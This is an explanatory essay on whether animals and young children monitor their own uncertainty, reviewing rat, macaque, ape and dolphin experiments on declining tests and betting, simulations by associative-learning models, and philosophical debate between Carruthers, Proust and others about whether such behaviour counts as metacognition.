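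Ted Ruffman and colleagues found a contrast of this kind in three-year-olds. The children heard stories in which a character had a false belief about where something was. They said where the character would go, then bet counters that they could later exchange for stickers. Their bets on other events were sensitive to the real odds, so they understood the game well enough. In the false-belief stories, they tended to bet heavily on the wrong place, even though they looked at the right one. Caution cannot explain heavy bets on a wrong answer. The children had information that guided their gaze, but they did not use it when they answered or bet.

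## Does declining a test show that an animal monitors its own uncertainty?

An animal that declines a test is also placing a bet, since it gives up the chance of a large reward for a smaller certain one. The payoffs can mislead researchers, as they can in wagering experiments with people. An experiment on rats published by Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal in 2007 illustrates the problem.

Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, describes a procedure in which a rat heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to classify it as short or long. The four short noises lasted up to 3.62 seconds and the four long ones at least 4.42, so the noises nearest the middle were the hardest to classify. On two-thirds of the trials, two small openings lit up after the noise. If the rat poked its nose into one, the test began and two levers came out, one for "short" and one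 for "long". A correct press earned six food pellets and a wrong one earned nothing. If the rat chose the other opening, it got three pellets and skipped the test. On the remaining third of the trials, only the test opening lit up, so the rat had to take the test.

Foote and Crystal found that rats declined tests more often when the noises were hard to classify. The rats' accuracy fell as the noises got harder, and it fell further on tests they had to take than on tests they chose. Foote and Crystal took both patterns as evidence that a rat knows whether it knows the answer.

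### Six pellets or three

If p is the rat's chance of being right, taking the test earns 6p pellets on average and declining earns 3, so declining earns more only when p is below one half. But a rat that presses a lever at random will be right half the time. It therefore gains nothing by declining, even when it has no idea how long the noise was, and it gets less food on average by declining when it has some idea.

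Jacob Falkovich (2022), in the blog post *Metacognition in the rat*, criticises the study on this ground. If a correct answer had earned five pellets, he points out, a rat would have needed to be at least 60 per cent sure before guessing was worthwhile. (The text of Foote (2010), *Play It Again*, her doctoral dissertation, gives the reward for declining as one pellet, but its diagram gives three, as do Crystal's later accounts. With one pellet, declining would make even less sense.)

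Five of the eight rats took about 98 per cent of the tests they could have declined. Foote and Crystal suggested that these rats had not learned what the openings did, and treated their results as no evidence either way. Falkovich thinks the rats had learned all they needed to know, since no strategy earns more pellets than always taking the test.

The case for metacognition therefore depends on three rats. Falkovich estimates from the graphs that they declined about 0, 20 and 40 per cent of the easiest tests and 15, 45 and 70 per cent of the hardest. All three declined more often as the tests got harder. But the rat that declined most often was right on over 95 per cent of the easiest tests when it had to take them, so it lost an average of about 2.7 pellets each time it declined one.

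Well before Falkovich's post, Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Metacognition in animals: how do we know that they know?*, noticed that a rat with these payoffs should never decline, and suggested that the rats disliked risk, which could justify their refusals. In their model, a reward of A pellets has a subjective value of A^c, where c is below 1 for an animal that dislikes risk. The rat should then decline when p is below 0.5^c. The value of c that best fits the refusals is 0.46, which puts the threshold at about 73 per cent. A dislike of risk thus affects a rat's refusals much as a dislike of losses affects a person's bets.

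But Jozefowiez and colleagues chose this value of c because it reproduces the refusals, so the refusals cannot also confirm it. Falkovich quotes a remark from the 2007 paper that rats seek risk in a similar situation. If these rats do too, c would be above 1, the threshold would be below one half, and every refusal would be a mistake. Researchers could test whether the rats seek risk by offering each one a choice between three certain pellets and an even chance of six, with no noise to judge.

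The difference in accuracy is too large for declining alone to explain. According to Falkovich, even rats that seldom declined were right on about 75 per cent of the hardest tests when they could decline, and on just under 50 per cent when they could not. Suppose a rat would get 50 out of 100 hard tests right and declines 15 of them. Even if it would have failed all 15, it would get 50 of the other 85 right, or 59 per cent. Chance, or some disruption when the second opening did not light up, might explain the rest of the difference.

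Falkovich's own explanation is that the rats sorted the noises into short, medium and long, and learned to decline after the medium ones. When such a rat has to take the test after a medium noise, it can only guess. This could explain why a rat sometimes declines an easy test, since it may mistake a short noise for a medium one. But it doesn't explain the accuracy gap any better. If a rat heard 15 of 100 hard noises as medium, guessed on those and got 75 per cent of the rest right, it would be right on about 71 per cent of forced tests, well above the rats' actual accuracy.

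### Learning which tests to avoid

An animal can gain more reward by declining some tests without monitoring its own uncertainty, because it can learn from past rewards which tests to avoid. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to an animal and an error −1. It is right about 90 per cent of easy stimuli, 65 per cent of medium ones and 50 per cent of those on the boundary between the two categories. Over many trials it will learn that answering is worth an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 after an easy stimulus, 0.3 after a medium one and 0 at the boundary. If it has also learned that declining is worth 0.1, it will decline only at the boundary.

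An animal that estimates its own chance of being right would do the same, because answering is worth more than 0.1 only when that chance is above 55 per cent. Changing the reward for declining doesn't help tell the two animals apart, because if declining becomes worth 0.4, both will start to decline medium stimuli as well.

In 1999 Alastair Inman and Sara Shettleworth proposed using accuracy to distinguish an animal that monitors its own uncertainty from one that has merely learned to avoid particular stimuli. They argued that the second animal should do equally well on the tests it chooses and the tests it has to take. The comparison has to be between stimuli of the same difficulty, since any animal that avoids hard stimuli will raise its average on the tests it chooses.

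But the argument does not account for noise in perception. Suppose a medium stimulus looks easy on half of its presentations, and the animal is then right 80 per cent of the time. On the other half it looks like a boundary stimulus, and the animal is right 50 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on forced tests is therefore 65 per cent. When it can decline, it skips the presentations that look like boundary stimuli, and its accuracy on the rest is 80 per cent. The stimulus on the screen is the same each time, but accuracy rises because the animal has learned to respond to how the stimulus looks.

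### Simulated animals that pass

J. David Smith, Michael Beran and two colleagues simulated an animal of this kind in *The comparative study of metacognition* (2008). As Crystal and Foote explain, training gives the responses "short" and "long" a strength that is greatest for the noises at the two ends of the range and falls exponentially towards the middle. Past rewards for declining give that response a low strength that is the same for every noise. The simulated animal makes whichever response is strongest. Near the middle, "short" and "long" are both weaker than declining, so it declines. The simulation reproduced both the increase in refusals and the accuracy gap.

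Crystal and Foote accept that this model can explain their own rats' behaviour. It also requires less learning than Falkovich's three-category account, in which rats must learn to decline the test after medium noises. The simulated animal has learned nothing specific about the middle of the range.

Jozefowiez and colleagues' model assumes only that perception is noisy and that an animal makes the response with the highest expected payoff, given what it has perceived. They first fitted the amount of perceptual noise to the rats' accuracy on forced tests, then fitted c to the refusals. The model met both of the usual criteria for metacognition. It predicted an accuracy gap at every duration, whereas the rats had one only for the hardest noises, and it predicted fewer refusals of the easiest noises than the rats made.

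Crystal describes another simulation, by Mike Le Pelley, which uses basic principles of associative learning and applies to a wider range of experiments. It reproduced the results of Foote and Crystal's rat study and several monkey studies, including some designed to rule out associative explanations.

Simulated animals without metacognition also produce the two patterns, so observing these patterns in rats or monkeys is weak evidence that they have metacognition. The simulations don't show that these animals lack it. Jozefowiez and colleagues add that if their model failed on some new task, that would be evidence only against that model, because another simple model might succeed. They and Crystal both want someone to build an explicit model of metacognition and test whether it fits the data better than the simple models do.

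In Jozefowiez and colleagues' model, the value of answering is the size of the reward multiplied by the probability that the answer is right, given what the simulated animal has perceived. The model therefore contains a confidence signal, even though nothing in it represents the animal's own mind. Jozefowiez and colleagues say that animals can obviously judge how difficult a task is, and that the dispute is over how they do it. Their model is an alternative to the claim that animals think about their own uncertainty, but it gives no reason to doubt that an internal confidence signal guides animals' decisions to decline a test.

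### Delaying the feedback

The animal in the worked example has to learn that answering is worth nothing at the boundary. Smith and colleagues tried to prevent this learning in 2006 by delaying the feedback. Their monkeys did the sparse-or-dense pixel task, and declined by moving a joystick down to a question mark. Food and 20-second timeouts came only after each block of four trials, with all the food before all the timeouts, so a monkey could not easily tell which answer had led to which result. One monkey still declined most often near the middle of the range.

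Delayed feedback makes it much less likely that this monkey had learned from penalties to avoid particular densities. The monkeys had first practised with immediate feedback, but on other ranges of density. Crystal and Foote argue that the model with a constant tendency to decline still applies. The monkeys had earned food in earlier experiments by moving the joystick down, the same movement they used to decline, and this could have left them with a weak tendency to make it. In the middle of the range, that tendency would be stronger than the tendencies to answer "sparse" or "dense".

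The monkeys' lower accuracy in the middle doesn't show that these responses were weaker there, as Crystal and Foote infer. A monkey might respond just as strongly to every box and still be wrong half the time in the middle because it often misperceives the density. Their explanation could still be right, but the accuracy data alone don't support it over the alternatives.

Crystal and Foote have a better argument, that declining can bring in food faster. In another 2006 experiment, Beran and colleagues had monkeys judge whether a display contained more or fewer dots than a set number. Declining earned no food, no information and no easy next trial, but it avoided the 20-second timeout that followed a wrong answer. Suppose each trial takes 5 seconds, and a monkey alternates between easy trials, which it always gets right, and trials on which it can only guess. If it always answers, two trials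 bring 1.5 pellets and take 20 seconds on average, which is 4.5 pellets a minute. If it declines the guesses, two trials bring one pellet and take 10 seconds, which is 6 a minute. In Crystal and Foote's own simulation, which used the experiment's real payoffs, some tendency to decline likewise brought in the most food per minute.

Researchers cannot solve this problem by removing every benefit of declining. As Jozefowiez and colleagues point out, even an animal that recognised its own ignorance would then have no reason to decline. Researchers can more sensibly aim to stop the animal from learning which particular stimuli to decline.

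### Choosing before the test appears

Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment tested memory instead of perception. Two rhesus monkeys had to pick out a picture they had seen earlier. Before the test pictures appeared, the monkeys chose whether to take the test. A correct answer earned a peanut, and declining earned an ordinary food pellet.

When Hampton varied the delay from 12.5 to 200 seconds, one monkey declined more often after longer delays. It was also more accurate on tests it chose to take than on tests it had to take, especially after the longest delays. The monkey chose before the test pictures appeared, so it could not have been declining because a test looked difficult or because it was wavering between the pictures.

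The monkey could instead have used the length of the delay to decide when to decline. Hampton's other monkey seems to have done this, since it was no more accurate on the tests it chose when the delays varied. Pigeons in similar experiments also declined more often after long delays without becoming more accurate. Using time alone cannot make an animal more accurate on the tests it chooses at a given delay. If a monkey is right 60 per cent of the time after 100 seconds and declines some of those tests at random, it will be right on 60 per cent of the rest. To do better, it needs something that distinguishes one 100-second trial from another, such as how well it remembers the picture.

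Jozefowiez and colleagues had to change their model to explain these results. The model represents forgetting by making the remembered value of a picture vary more widely as the delay gets longer. The simulated monkey declines when this value falls in an uncertain zone between the possible answers. As the delay grows, more of the remembered values fall in this zone at first, but later many land beyond it, often on the wrong side. The simulated monkey therefore declined more at first and then less, unlike Hampton's monkeys. The model matched them only when Jozefowiez and colleagues let the zone widen with the delay, which requires the monkey to keep track of time as well as remember the picture.

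Hampton also ran trials on which no picture appeared before the choice. The monkeys declined these more often than normal trials, and Foote reports that they did so from the first session. Nobody had trained them to decline when a picture was missing, so a learned habit is a less likely explanation. Crystal and Foote reply that the last picture the monkey had seen was from an earlier trial, so the memory trace of that picture would by then be weaker than the constant tendency to decline.

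In this reply, Crystal and Foote assume that the monkey uses the strength of its memory to decide whether to take the test. Memory strength is internal and varies with the chance of success, so it is a confidence signal. They do not call this metacognition because they reserve the word for a second representation that is about the memory. They are right that the experiment does not demonstrate one, and whether a private signal could ever amount to one is a separate question. But the more modest conclusion still stands, since in both explanations the monkey responds to the state of its own memory.

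### Betting on a new task

In 2007 Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace reported that monkeys trained to bet on their perceptual judgements could then bet appropriately in a memory task. If a monkey had learned only to bet high after certain lines or shapes, that would not have helped in the new task. Jozefowiez and colleagues admit that their model may not easily explain this result. In the model, a response transfers between tasks only if the stimuli are similar enough, and a remembered picture has little in common with a line on a screen.

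Monkeys can also transfer the decline response to new tasks. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys that had learned to decline difficult judgements of arc length could decline tests of which event had come first. A monkey that declined had to touch a red bar several times to earn a pellet, and the experimenters adjusted the number of touches for each animal. Foote and Crystal's rats, by contrast, all had the same payoffs, regardless of their individual attitudes to risk.

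Some researchers let animals bet time instead of food. After answering, the animal waits for a reward that may not come, and a more confident animal should wait longer. This gives researchers a graded measure of confidence on every trial, rather than a yes or no. Joo and colleagues (2021), in *Rats use memory confidence to guide decisions*, collected thousands of trials from each rat in a spatial memory task and found that the rats consistently bet more time when they were right. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* reports that four macaques' waiting times distinguished right from wrong answers in both a memory task and a perceptual task.

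Time bets, in which an animal bets on its answer by waiting for food, are better evidence than the 2007 rats' refusals to take a test, because they don't depend on whether three certain pellets are worth more than a chance of six. But an animal might wait longer just because strong memories have more often led to food in the past. And in any task where the bet follows the answer, the animal can also use its own behaviour while answering as a cue, which would carry over easily to new tasks.

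### The animal's own hesitation

Hampton counts an animal's hesitation as a public cue, like the length of a delay, because an observer could detect it too. If a monkey hesitates more on difficult trials, it can learn to decline or bet low whenever it has hesitated, much as it might learn to respond to a light.

Declining whenever it wavers could raise a monkey's accuracy. Suppose a monkey would get 75 out of 100 trials right if it answered them all, and it wavers on 15 of the 25 it would get wrong and 15 of the 75 it would get right. If it declines those 30 trials, it will answer 70 and get 60 right, which raises its accuracy from 75 to 86 per cent. The same rule will work in any new task that makes the monkey waver.

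Some animals waver before declining a trial. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty when choices are more difficult*, Allritz, McEwen and Call (2021) describe a dolphin that pressed one paddle for high tones, another for low tones and a third to escape to an easier trial. It wavered most at the pitches where it escaped most, and often wavered just before escaping. A rhesus monkey named Murph moved his joystick back and forth more on trials he went on to decline.

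Allritz and colleagues also tested three chimpanzees. The chimpanzees learned to touch five pictures in a fixed order, then saw two at a time and had to touch the earlier one first. The task is easier when the two pictures are far apart in the sequence. All three chimpanzees moved their hands back and forth between the pictures more often on difficult trials, although they were very accurate throughout. They could not decline trials, so the experiment shows that wavering could be a useful cue to difficulty for chimpanzees, but not that they use it.

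People also seem to judge their confidence partly by cues such as hesitation. Allritz and colleagues cite an analysis of 76 datasets, with 4,089 participants, in which slower answers tended to come with lower confidence (an average correlation of −0.24). In another study, muscle recordings sometimes picked up slight movements of the wrong hand before people answered. When these movements occurred, slow answers were more closely linked to the feeling of having nearly made a mistake. Some researchers regard an animal's response to its own wavering as a mere conditioned response. Others think it unfair to deny that this is metacognition when people's confidence depends partly on the same cue.

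Experimenters can find out which kind of cue an animal uses without settling the dispute over the word. They can have it choose whether to take the test before any possible answers appear, as Hampton did, or compare trials on which it hesitated equally long. If it is still more accurate on the tests it chooses, it must be using something other than its hesitation. Foote and Crystal's rats also chose before the levers came out, but this may have been a weaker safeguard. Each lever had a fixed meaning, so a rat could in principle have begun leaning towards one side while the noise was still playing.

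### Looking before choosing

Animals need a lot of training to decline a test or bet on their answers, and they may learn many useful habits during it. Tasks in which they can look for missing information usually require less training. Subias and colleagues describe one in which an experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, sometimes in view of the ape and sometimes behind a screen. The ape can bend down and look inside the tubes before choosing one. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans all look more often when they have not seen where the food went.

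An ape might look around until it sees food and then reach for it, without registering that it didn't know where the food was. Two findings count against this explanation. Apes that can locate food by sound look less often after hearing it rattle in a tube, although they still can't see it. And when looking takes more effort, apes that saw the food being hidden look much less, while those that didn't see it keep looking.

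Another possibility is response competition, in which an ape looks only because it has no strong urge to reach for any particular tube. If so, a more attractive reward should strengthen the urge to reach and reduce looking. In the one published test with apes, they looked more often for a more attractive reward, even when they already knew where the food was. A person might similarly check her pocket twice for an expensive ticket. But Subias and colleagues caution that the apes may just enjoy looking at good food.

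Foote and Crystal later adapted the idea for rats, which could ask to hear a noise again before classifying it. If rats know when they have heard a noise badly, they should be less accurate after repeats they ask for than after repeats they are forced to hear. Suppose a rat is attentive on half of the trials. After hearing a difficult noise twice, it is right 80 per cent of the time if it was attentive and 60 per cent if it was not. If it asks for a repeat only when it was inattentive, it will be right after 60 per cent of the repeats it asks for and 70 per cent of forced repeats. A rat that asks at random would show no difference.

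The rats showed this difference, and in her 2010 dissertation Foote concluded that the data demonstrated metacognition. But when she and Crystal published the experiment in 2012, they reported that other parts of the data did not fit that conclusion. In the abstract, which Falkovich quotes, they write that the results "call into question previous findings" of metacognition in rats, which include their own.

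More recent experiments with rats are also inconclusive. In *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information*, rats looked behind them much more often in a memory task, where they had to do so to get information they needed, than in a simple reaction task, where they did not. But they might have learned that looking back helps in one task and not the other, without noticing on any given trial that they lacked information. In *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*, a pilot study, none of the four rats looked for information in advance when it would have helped them.

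### Differences between species

Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes, and that simple associative learning cannot fully explain the primate results. Crystal, writing five years earlier, thought that claiming a consensus would not settle the controversy. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the claim is only that a confidence signal guides these animals' choices. Hampton's memory tests and the transfer of bets together support this claim for macaques, because an explanation based on particular stimuli would have to account for the monkeys' choices about memory tests they had not yet seen as well as their bets on unfamiliar tasks.

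The evidence for other species is less clear. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* also lists dolphins, rats and western scrub jays among the animals that may have metacognitive abilities. Early experiments with pigeons found no evidence of metacognition, but some later ones with different tasks did. Rats have done better in memory tests than they did in the 2007 experiment. They had to choose whether to take each memory test before seeing it, and their choices changed appropriately when there was nothing to remember, when extra samples made remembering easier and when the delay changed. Many studies of capuchin monkeys have given mixed results.

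Other explanations remain even for the apes and macaques. Anxiety could explain why they decline tests, and Subias and colleagues mention a similar proposal that they look in tubes out of curiosity. Monkeys, like people, are also prone to metacognitive illusions, in which an indirect cue, such as how similar the test pictures are, makes them overconfident or underconfident. These illusions suggest that monkeys' confidence depends partly on such cues, not only on how well they remember.

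The psychologist Josep Call has argued that the mixture of successes and failures across species counts against simpler explanations. Nearly all animals can learn by association, so if that were enough to pass these tests, we would expect more species to pass. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the tests suit every species equally well. Jozefowiez and colleagues suggest that pigeons fail the memory test because they attend so closely to the length of the delay that they ignore how well they remember. If so, a pigeon could fail the test despite having a usable confidence signal.

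Species may also differ in their attitude to risk. Crystal cites an experiment in which how often capuchins declined depended on how risky it was to answer, so some of their earlier failures may have been due more to the payoffs than to an inability to tell when they were guessing. Comparisons between species would be more informative if experimenters measured each animal's attitude to risk on gambles that need no judgement and set the reward for declining accordingly.

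## Is using one's uncertainty the same as representing one's own mind?

Suppose the controls succeed, and a macaque declines a test because of an internal signal that varies with its chance of being right. Researchers who accept this still disagree about whether the macaque has shown metacognition, partly because they define the word differently and partly because they disagree about what goes on in the animal's mind.

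*Comparative Metacognition* (Carruthers and Williams, 2019) illustrates the difference between a first-order process and metarepresentation with two thoughts someone might have while comparing lines on a screen. "The left-hand line is longer" is about the lines, while "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer" is about the thinker.

### Is control enough?

Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, argue that associative mechanisms explain some of the important results poorly, and that the animals' capacities are cognitive and decisional. Researchers who share this view make claims of different strengths. A modest claim is that a process is metacognitive if it checks the output of other processes and changes what the animal does. Such a process lets an answer through if it seems good enough, and otherwise prompts the animal to decline or look for more information.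 A bolder claim is that monkeys are aware of their own uncertainty, as people say they are when they decline the same trials.

Smith's group later found that an extra demand on macaques' attention disrupted their use of the uncertainty response. A simple habit should need little attention, so the finding suggests that declining a trial is a controlled decision. Carruthers accepts this and calls such processes executive. He objects only to treating them as thoughts about thinking. Attention, for example, changes what a person sees without representing her seeing. One process can even monitor another without representing it. According to Carruthers and Williams, the brain continually checks unattended sights and memories for relevance, and nobody calls this metacognition, because the brain is checking whether something in the world matters.

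They also think people's reports of their reasons are weak evidence for the bolder version. People are good at explaining their behaviour after the fact but poor at identifying which of their mental states caused it. Even if a woman knew she was uncertain when she declined a trial, the uncertainty itself may have made her decline, and her knowledge of it may have made no difference.

### Uncertainty as a sense of risk

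On Carruthers and Williams's account, a macaque looking at a box of middling density imagines answering "sparse" and then "dense", and expects a timeout each time. Declining leads straight to the next trial, so it feels like the best option. The macaque's uncertainty affects all these forecasts, but the forecasts are about food and timeouts, not about the macaque.

They cite capuchins in support. When a task offered two possible answers, capuchins did not decline adaptively, and Carruthers and J. Brendan Ritchie suggested that they were simply less sensitive to risk than macaques. Michael Beran and colleagues then gave capuchins six possible answers, which cut the chance of guessing correctly from 50 per cent to below 20, and the capuchins began to decline adaptively. This is only weak evidence for the risk account, because an animal that thought about its own uncertainty would also have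 more reason to decline when guesses rarely succeed.

Carruthers's account of memory tests works in the same way. He proposes that a failed memory search makes the monkey anxious. The monkey could follow a rule such as "take the test only if X was on the screen", where X is whatever picture it now remembers.

Some comparative psychologists reply that an animal might represent its own uncertainty without having a concept of uncertainty. Carruthers and Williams agree that this is possible. Someone who sees a dark shape in the forest and thinks "that might be dangerous" is thinking about a bear if the shape is a bear, even if she doesn't recognise it as one. But she does have a thought about it, and the monkey would likewise need to represent its own state, not just be in it.

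Carruthers and Williams treat the search for information as another first-order process. They suggest that an ape that looks into tubes before choosing one is in an emotional state whose content is a question, such as where the food is. Failing to find the answer in memory triggers this state, and finding the food ends it. Pigeons seem to have a similar state, since they will give up part of a meal to learn a few seconds earlier whether food is coming. In 2019 Carruthers and Williams held that such animals respond to their ignorance without representing it.

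They conceded more in 2022, when they divided metacognition into two kinds. In model-based metacognition, a thinker uses at least a simplified model of her own mind. In model-free metacognition, she represents one of her mental states or processes without such a model. This differs from model-free learning, which concerns the stored value of actions. They argued that curiosity and failed memory searches involve representations with the content "unknown", and that many animals decide how much mental effort to make by appraising an internal signal that represents how heavily they are using their executive resources.

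Carruthers and Williams thus accept now that animals can represent something about their own minds, though they still deny that the usual behavioural tests provide evidence of even a simple model of the mind. Their concession affects how we might interpret Robert Hampton's experiment, in which monkeys declined the memory test more often when no picture had appeared. If those monkeys searched their memories and failed, and a failed search produces a signal meaning "unknown", they may have been responding to a very basic representation of their own ignorance.

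### Feelings about one's own thinking

The philosopher Joëlle Proust thinks one kind of metacognition involves feelings but requires no concept of mind. Proust (2018, in *Metacognitive Diversity*) asks readers to try to recall Mark Twain's original surname. Someone who fails may still feel that the name will soon come to them. This feeling of knowing can keep them searching, even if they have no views about how memory works.

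Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, calls this procedural metacognition. She draws on the psychologist Asher Koriat's finding that such feelings depend mainly on how the thinking is going rather than what it is about. The cues include how soon an answer starts to come, how long the whole process takes and how many alternatives come to mind. People are unaware of using these cues, but the cues produce a conscious feeling, which people can act on or ignore. They learn from their successes and failures how far to rely on each cue.

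On this account, an animal must learn three things to decline tests well: how good it generally is at a type of task, how likely it is to succeed on the present trial, and how sure it needs to be, given the rewards. Proust cites an experiment in which macaques collected tokens on a screen by making correct sparse-or-dense judgements. If they made a mistake, they lost every token they had collected. Before answering, a monkey could cash in its tokens if it accepted a timeout, but it still had to answer the question. The monkeys cashed in most often when they were uncertain.

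When a monkey should cash in depends on both its chance of being right and how many tokens it has. Suppose a timeout is as bad for the monkey as losing half a token. With two tokens and a 90 per cent chance of being right, it would lose 0.2 tokens on average by answering. That is less than half a token, so it should keep going. If its chance is 60 per cent, the average loss is 0.8 tokens, so it should cash in first. With six tokens, it should cash in even at 90 per cent, because the average loss is 0.6 tokens.

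Cashing in did not let the monkeys escape the question, so a dislike of hard stimuli cannot easily explain their behaviour. Proust concludes that they combined uncertainty with reward. But Carruthers's macaque would do the same, because it would imagine answering, foresee losing its tokens and feel worse about the prospect when the evidence was weak.

The two sides also disagree about a memory experiment with chimpanzees. A correct answer sent food to a distant dispenser, where a chimpanzee could lose it by arriving too late. A sound announced the food only after a delay, so leaving before the sound made it easier to arrive in time. The chimpanzees tended to leave early when they had answered correctly. Proust takes this as a sign of confidence. Carruthers and Williams think a chimpanzee needed only to judge that the picture it had touched was the one shown on the screen earlier. The behaviour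 fits both explanations, because a firmer judgement about the picture would also make a chimpanzee leave sooner.

### Is a feeling of difficulty about the mind?

In *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, a commentary on Proust's 2013 book, Langland-Hassan asks why procedural metacognition should count as metacognition at all. He develops an objection by Josef Perner, who suggested that an animal may decline a trial because it judges the trial difficult. Difficulty depends on the animal's abilities, but many ordinary judgements also depend on who makes them. Someone who finds a room hot is judging the room, even though another person might find it cool.

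Proust's answer relies partly on a model with two mechanisms. One gathers evidence for each possible answer, and the other uses past successes and failures to adjust how much evidence the animal requires before it answers. We could naturally say that the second mechanism monitors confidence, but, as Langland-Hassan points out, we could equally say that it learns which questions are too hard to be worth answering. The mechanism would work the same way under either description.

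Proust thinks the feelings represent properties of the neural process that carries a thought, such as its speed, and not the thought's content. She therefore cannot settle the matter by saying that they represent what the animal is thinking. Langland-Hassan objects that her model describes a computation, which could in principle run on something other than neurons. He also warns against relaxing the requirement, because if any process that represents and adjusts another counts as metacognitive, then so do the predictions and corrections the brain makes when a person swats a fly or skips rope.

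Proust responds to a similar objection from Carruthers by saying that metacognition serves goals such as remembering or finding out, and that it works through conscious feelings which the agent can overrule. Someone about to leap over a stream usually asks whether she can jump that far, not whether she knows enough to jump. This account excludes fly-swatting, but it makes procedural metacognition harder to establish in animals, because a record of refusals does not show that the animal felt anything. Proust argues that animals need conscious feelings to weigh confidence against reward. But the simulated rats of Jozefowiez and colleagues made a similar comparison by multiplying the size of the reward by the probability of success.

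Langland-Hassan suggests another way to connect the animal tests with metacognition. Some philosophers think that people find out what they believe by considering the world. A man who wonders whether he believes it is raining can consider whether it is raining. This method does not explain how he knows that he has no idea whether it is raining in San Francisco, since he cannot learn this from any fact about the weather there. Langland-Hassan proposes that the man notices the question is very difficult and infers that he does not know the answer. If so, the monkey's sense of difficulty is one component of human self-knowledge, even if the monkey never makes the inference. This is a good reason to study the tests, but it means an animal could pass them without knowing anything about its own mind.

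### A second task that requires mindreading

Carruthers thinks people attribute mental states to themselves with the same ability they use to attribute them to others, which psychologists call mindreading. Autistic people often find mindreading difficult, so he predicted that they would judge their own uncertainty less accurately than other people but decline hard trials just as well. A 2019 experiment with adults, which he co-authored, found this pattern.

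The same group then studied bets in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2020), first testing 25 autistic children and adolescents and 25 non-autistic peers of similar age and IQ. On each trial, participants chose the denser of two patches of pixels or the lighter of two patches of blue. In the implicit task, they then picked a triangle, which won or lost 30 points, or a circle, which won or lost 10. In the explicit task, they instead answered "yes" or "no" to the question "Are you confident?", with the same points at stake. As in other two-choice wagers, anyone who cared only about points should always have taken the larger stake, but this was true of both tasks.

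In the second experiment, 160 students did one of these tasks, either on its own or while listening to short phrases spoken by actors. After a phrase such as "That's not what I was told", a student heard two words, such as "uneasy" and "provoked", and repeated the one that best described the speaker's state of mind. Nicholson and colleagues reasoned that if judging one's own confidence requires mindreading, it should compete with the listening task for the same resources.

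The table gives each group's average metacognitive efficiency. A score of 1 means that people's metacognition is as good as we would expect from their performance on the task.

| Comparison | Betting | Reporting confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic participants | 0.60 | 1.45 |
| Autistic participants | 1.04 | 0.51 |
| Students doing one task | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| Students also judging speakers' states of mind | 1.08 | 0.02 |

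Only the differences in reported confidence were statistically significant. Neither autism nor the second task affected how well people told the patches apart, so a general decline in performance cannot explain the results.

A third experiment tested whether any extra task would have reduced efficiency as much. Another 62 people reported their confidence while judging whether each speaker was male or female. Half heard the original recordings, and the other half heard the words in reverse order in a neutral voice, which made it almost impossible to infer a state of mind. Efficiency was 1.02 with the original recordings and 1.73 with the reversed ones, and neither score differed significantly from that of students who did no second task.

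Nicholson and colleagues conclude that confidence reports depend on mindreading but bets in these tasks do not. They suggest that an easy judgement produces a good mood, which makes people more willing to take risks. People can therefore bet well without noticing that the judgement was easy.

However, the evidence that bets were unaffected is weak. The students' results were only about 2.6 times as likely if the second task had no effect on bets as if it had one. For the comparison between autistic and non-autistic participants, the ratio was about 2.8. Both are below the ratio of 3 that Nicholson and colleagues require for firm evidence.

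The score of 0.02 also makes the effect on confidence reports look larger than it probably was. To calculate efficiency, researchers divide a person's metacognitive sensitivity by her sensitivity on the main task, so someone who barely beats chance on the main task can get an extreme score. Before this division, average metacognitive sensitivity fell from 1.76 to 1.13, so the students who were also judging speakers' states of mind still had a good sense of when they were right.

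Judging an emotion may also be harder than judging a speaker's sex, and Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge that it may demand more attention or working memory. In the closest control, which used the same recordings, the results were only 1.4 times as probable if the two second tasks had different effects as if they did not. A generally demanding task might be expected to disrupt bets too, but reporting confidence may need more working memory than choosing a shape. Nobody ran the male-or-female control with the betting task. Researchers could check this explanation with a second task that is as hard as judging emotions but involves no mindreading.

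Even if the results hold up, they count mainly against the idea that betting requires metarepresentation, not against procedural metacognition, since Proust also expects feelings to guide bets without mindreading. Carruthers and Williams allow that implicit and explicit metacognition might be separate capacities, but they see little reason to believe it. They add that if the two were separate, monkeys' abilities would no longer look like a first step towards human self-awareness.

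Nicholson and colleagues also argue that if implicit monitoring feeds into confidence reports, people who are good at one should be good at the other. Among the 50 young people who did both tasks, the correlation was almost exactly zero. But the researchers also note that people often use the ease of a judgement when they report their confidence. On this account, the same cue influences both bets and reports, so we would expect some correlation. A sample of 50 may have been too small to detect it, because by the researchers' calculation, reliably finding a correlation of 0.26 takes about 90 people.

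### What young children can do

Young children seem to act on uncertainty before they can describe it. Proust reviews a study by Frances Balcomb and LouAnn Gerken in which children aged about three and a half learned pairs of items and could skip memory questions about them. When the children later had to answer every question, they did better on the ones they had chosen to answer than on the ones they had skipped.

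In another study, Proust, Stéphane Bernard and Fabrice Clément found that three-year-olds declined difficult visual judgements adaptively. How well they did so was unrelated to their success on false-belief tests, in which children predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do. Kristen Lyons and Simona Ghetti, by contrast, found that children's refusals and verbal reports of confidence followed similar patterns between the ages of three and five. But Lyons and Ghetti had first taught the children to connect feelings of uncertainty with suitable words, which may have produced the similarity.

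Markus Paulus, Proust and Beate Sodian compared the two kinds of response on the same trials. Children aged about three and a half learned which object went with which animal, then rated their confidence on a scale of five smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for items they remembered than for items they had forgotten, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had answered correctly.

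These results suggest that children can use a confidence signal before they can report it reliably. They are weaker evidence that children do so without any mindreading ability. Carruthers and Williams believe that mindreading develops in early infancy, so on their view a three-year-old who fails a false-belief test may still be able to represent mental states.

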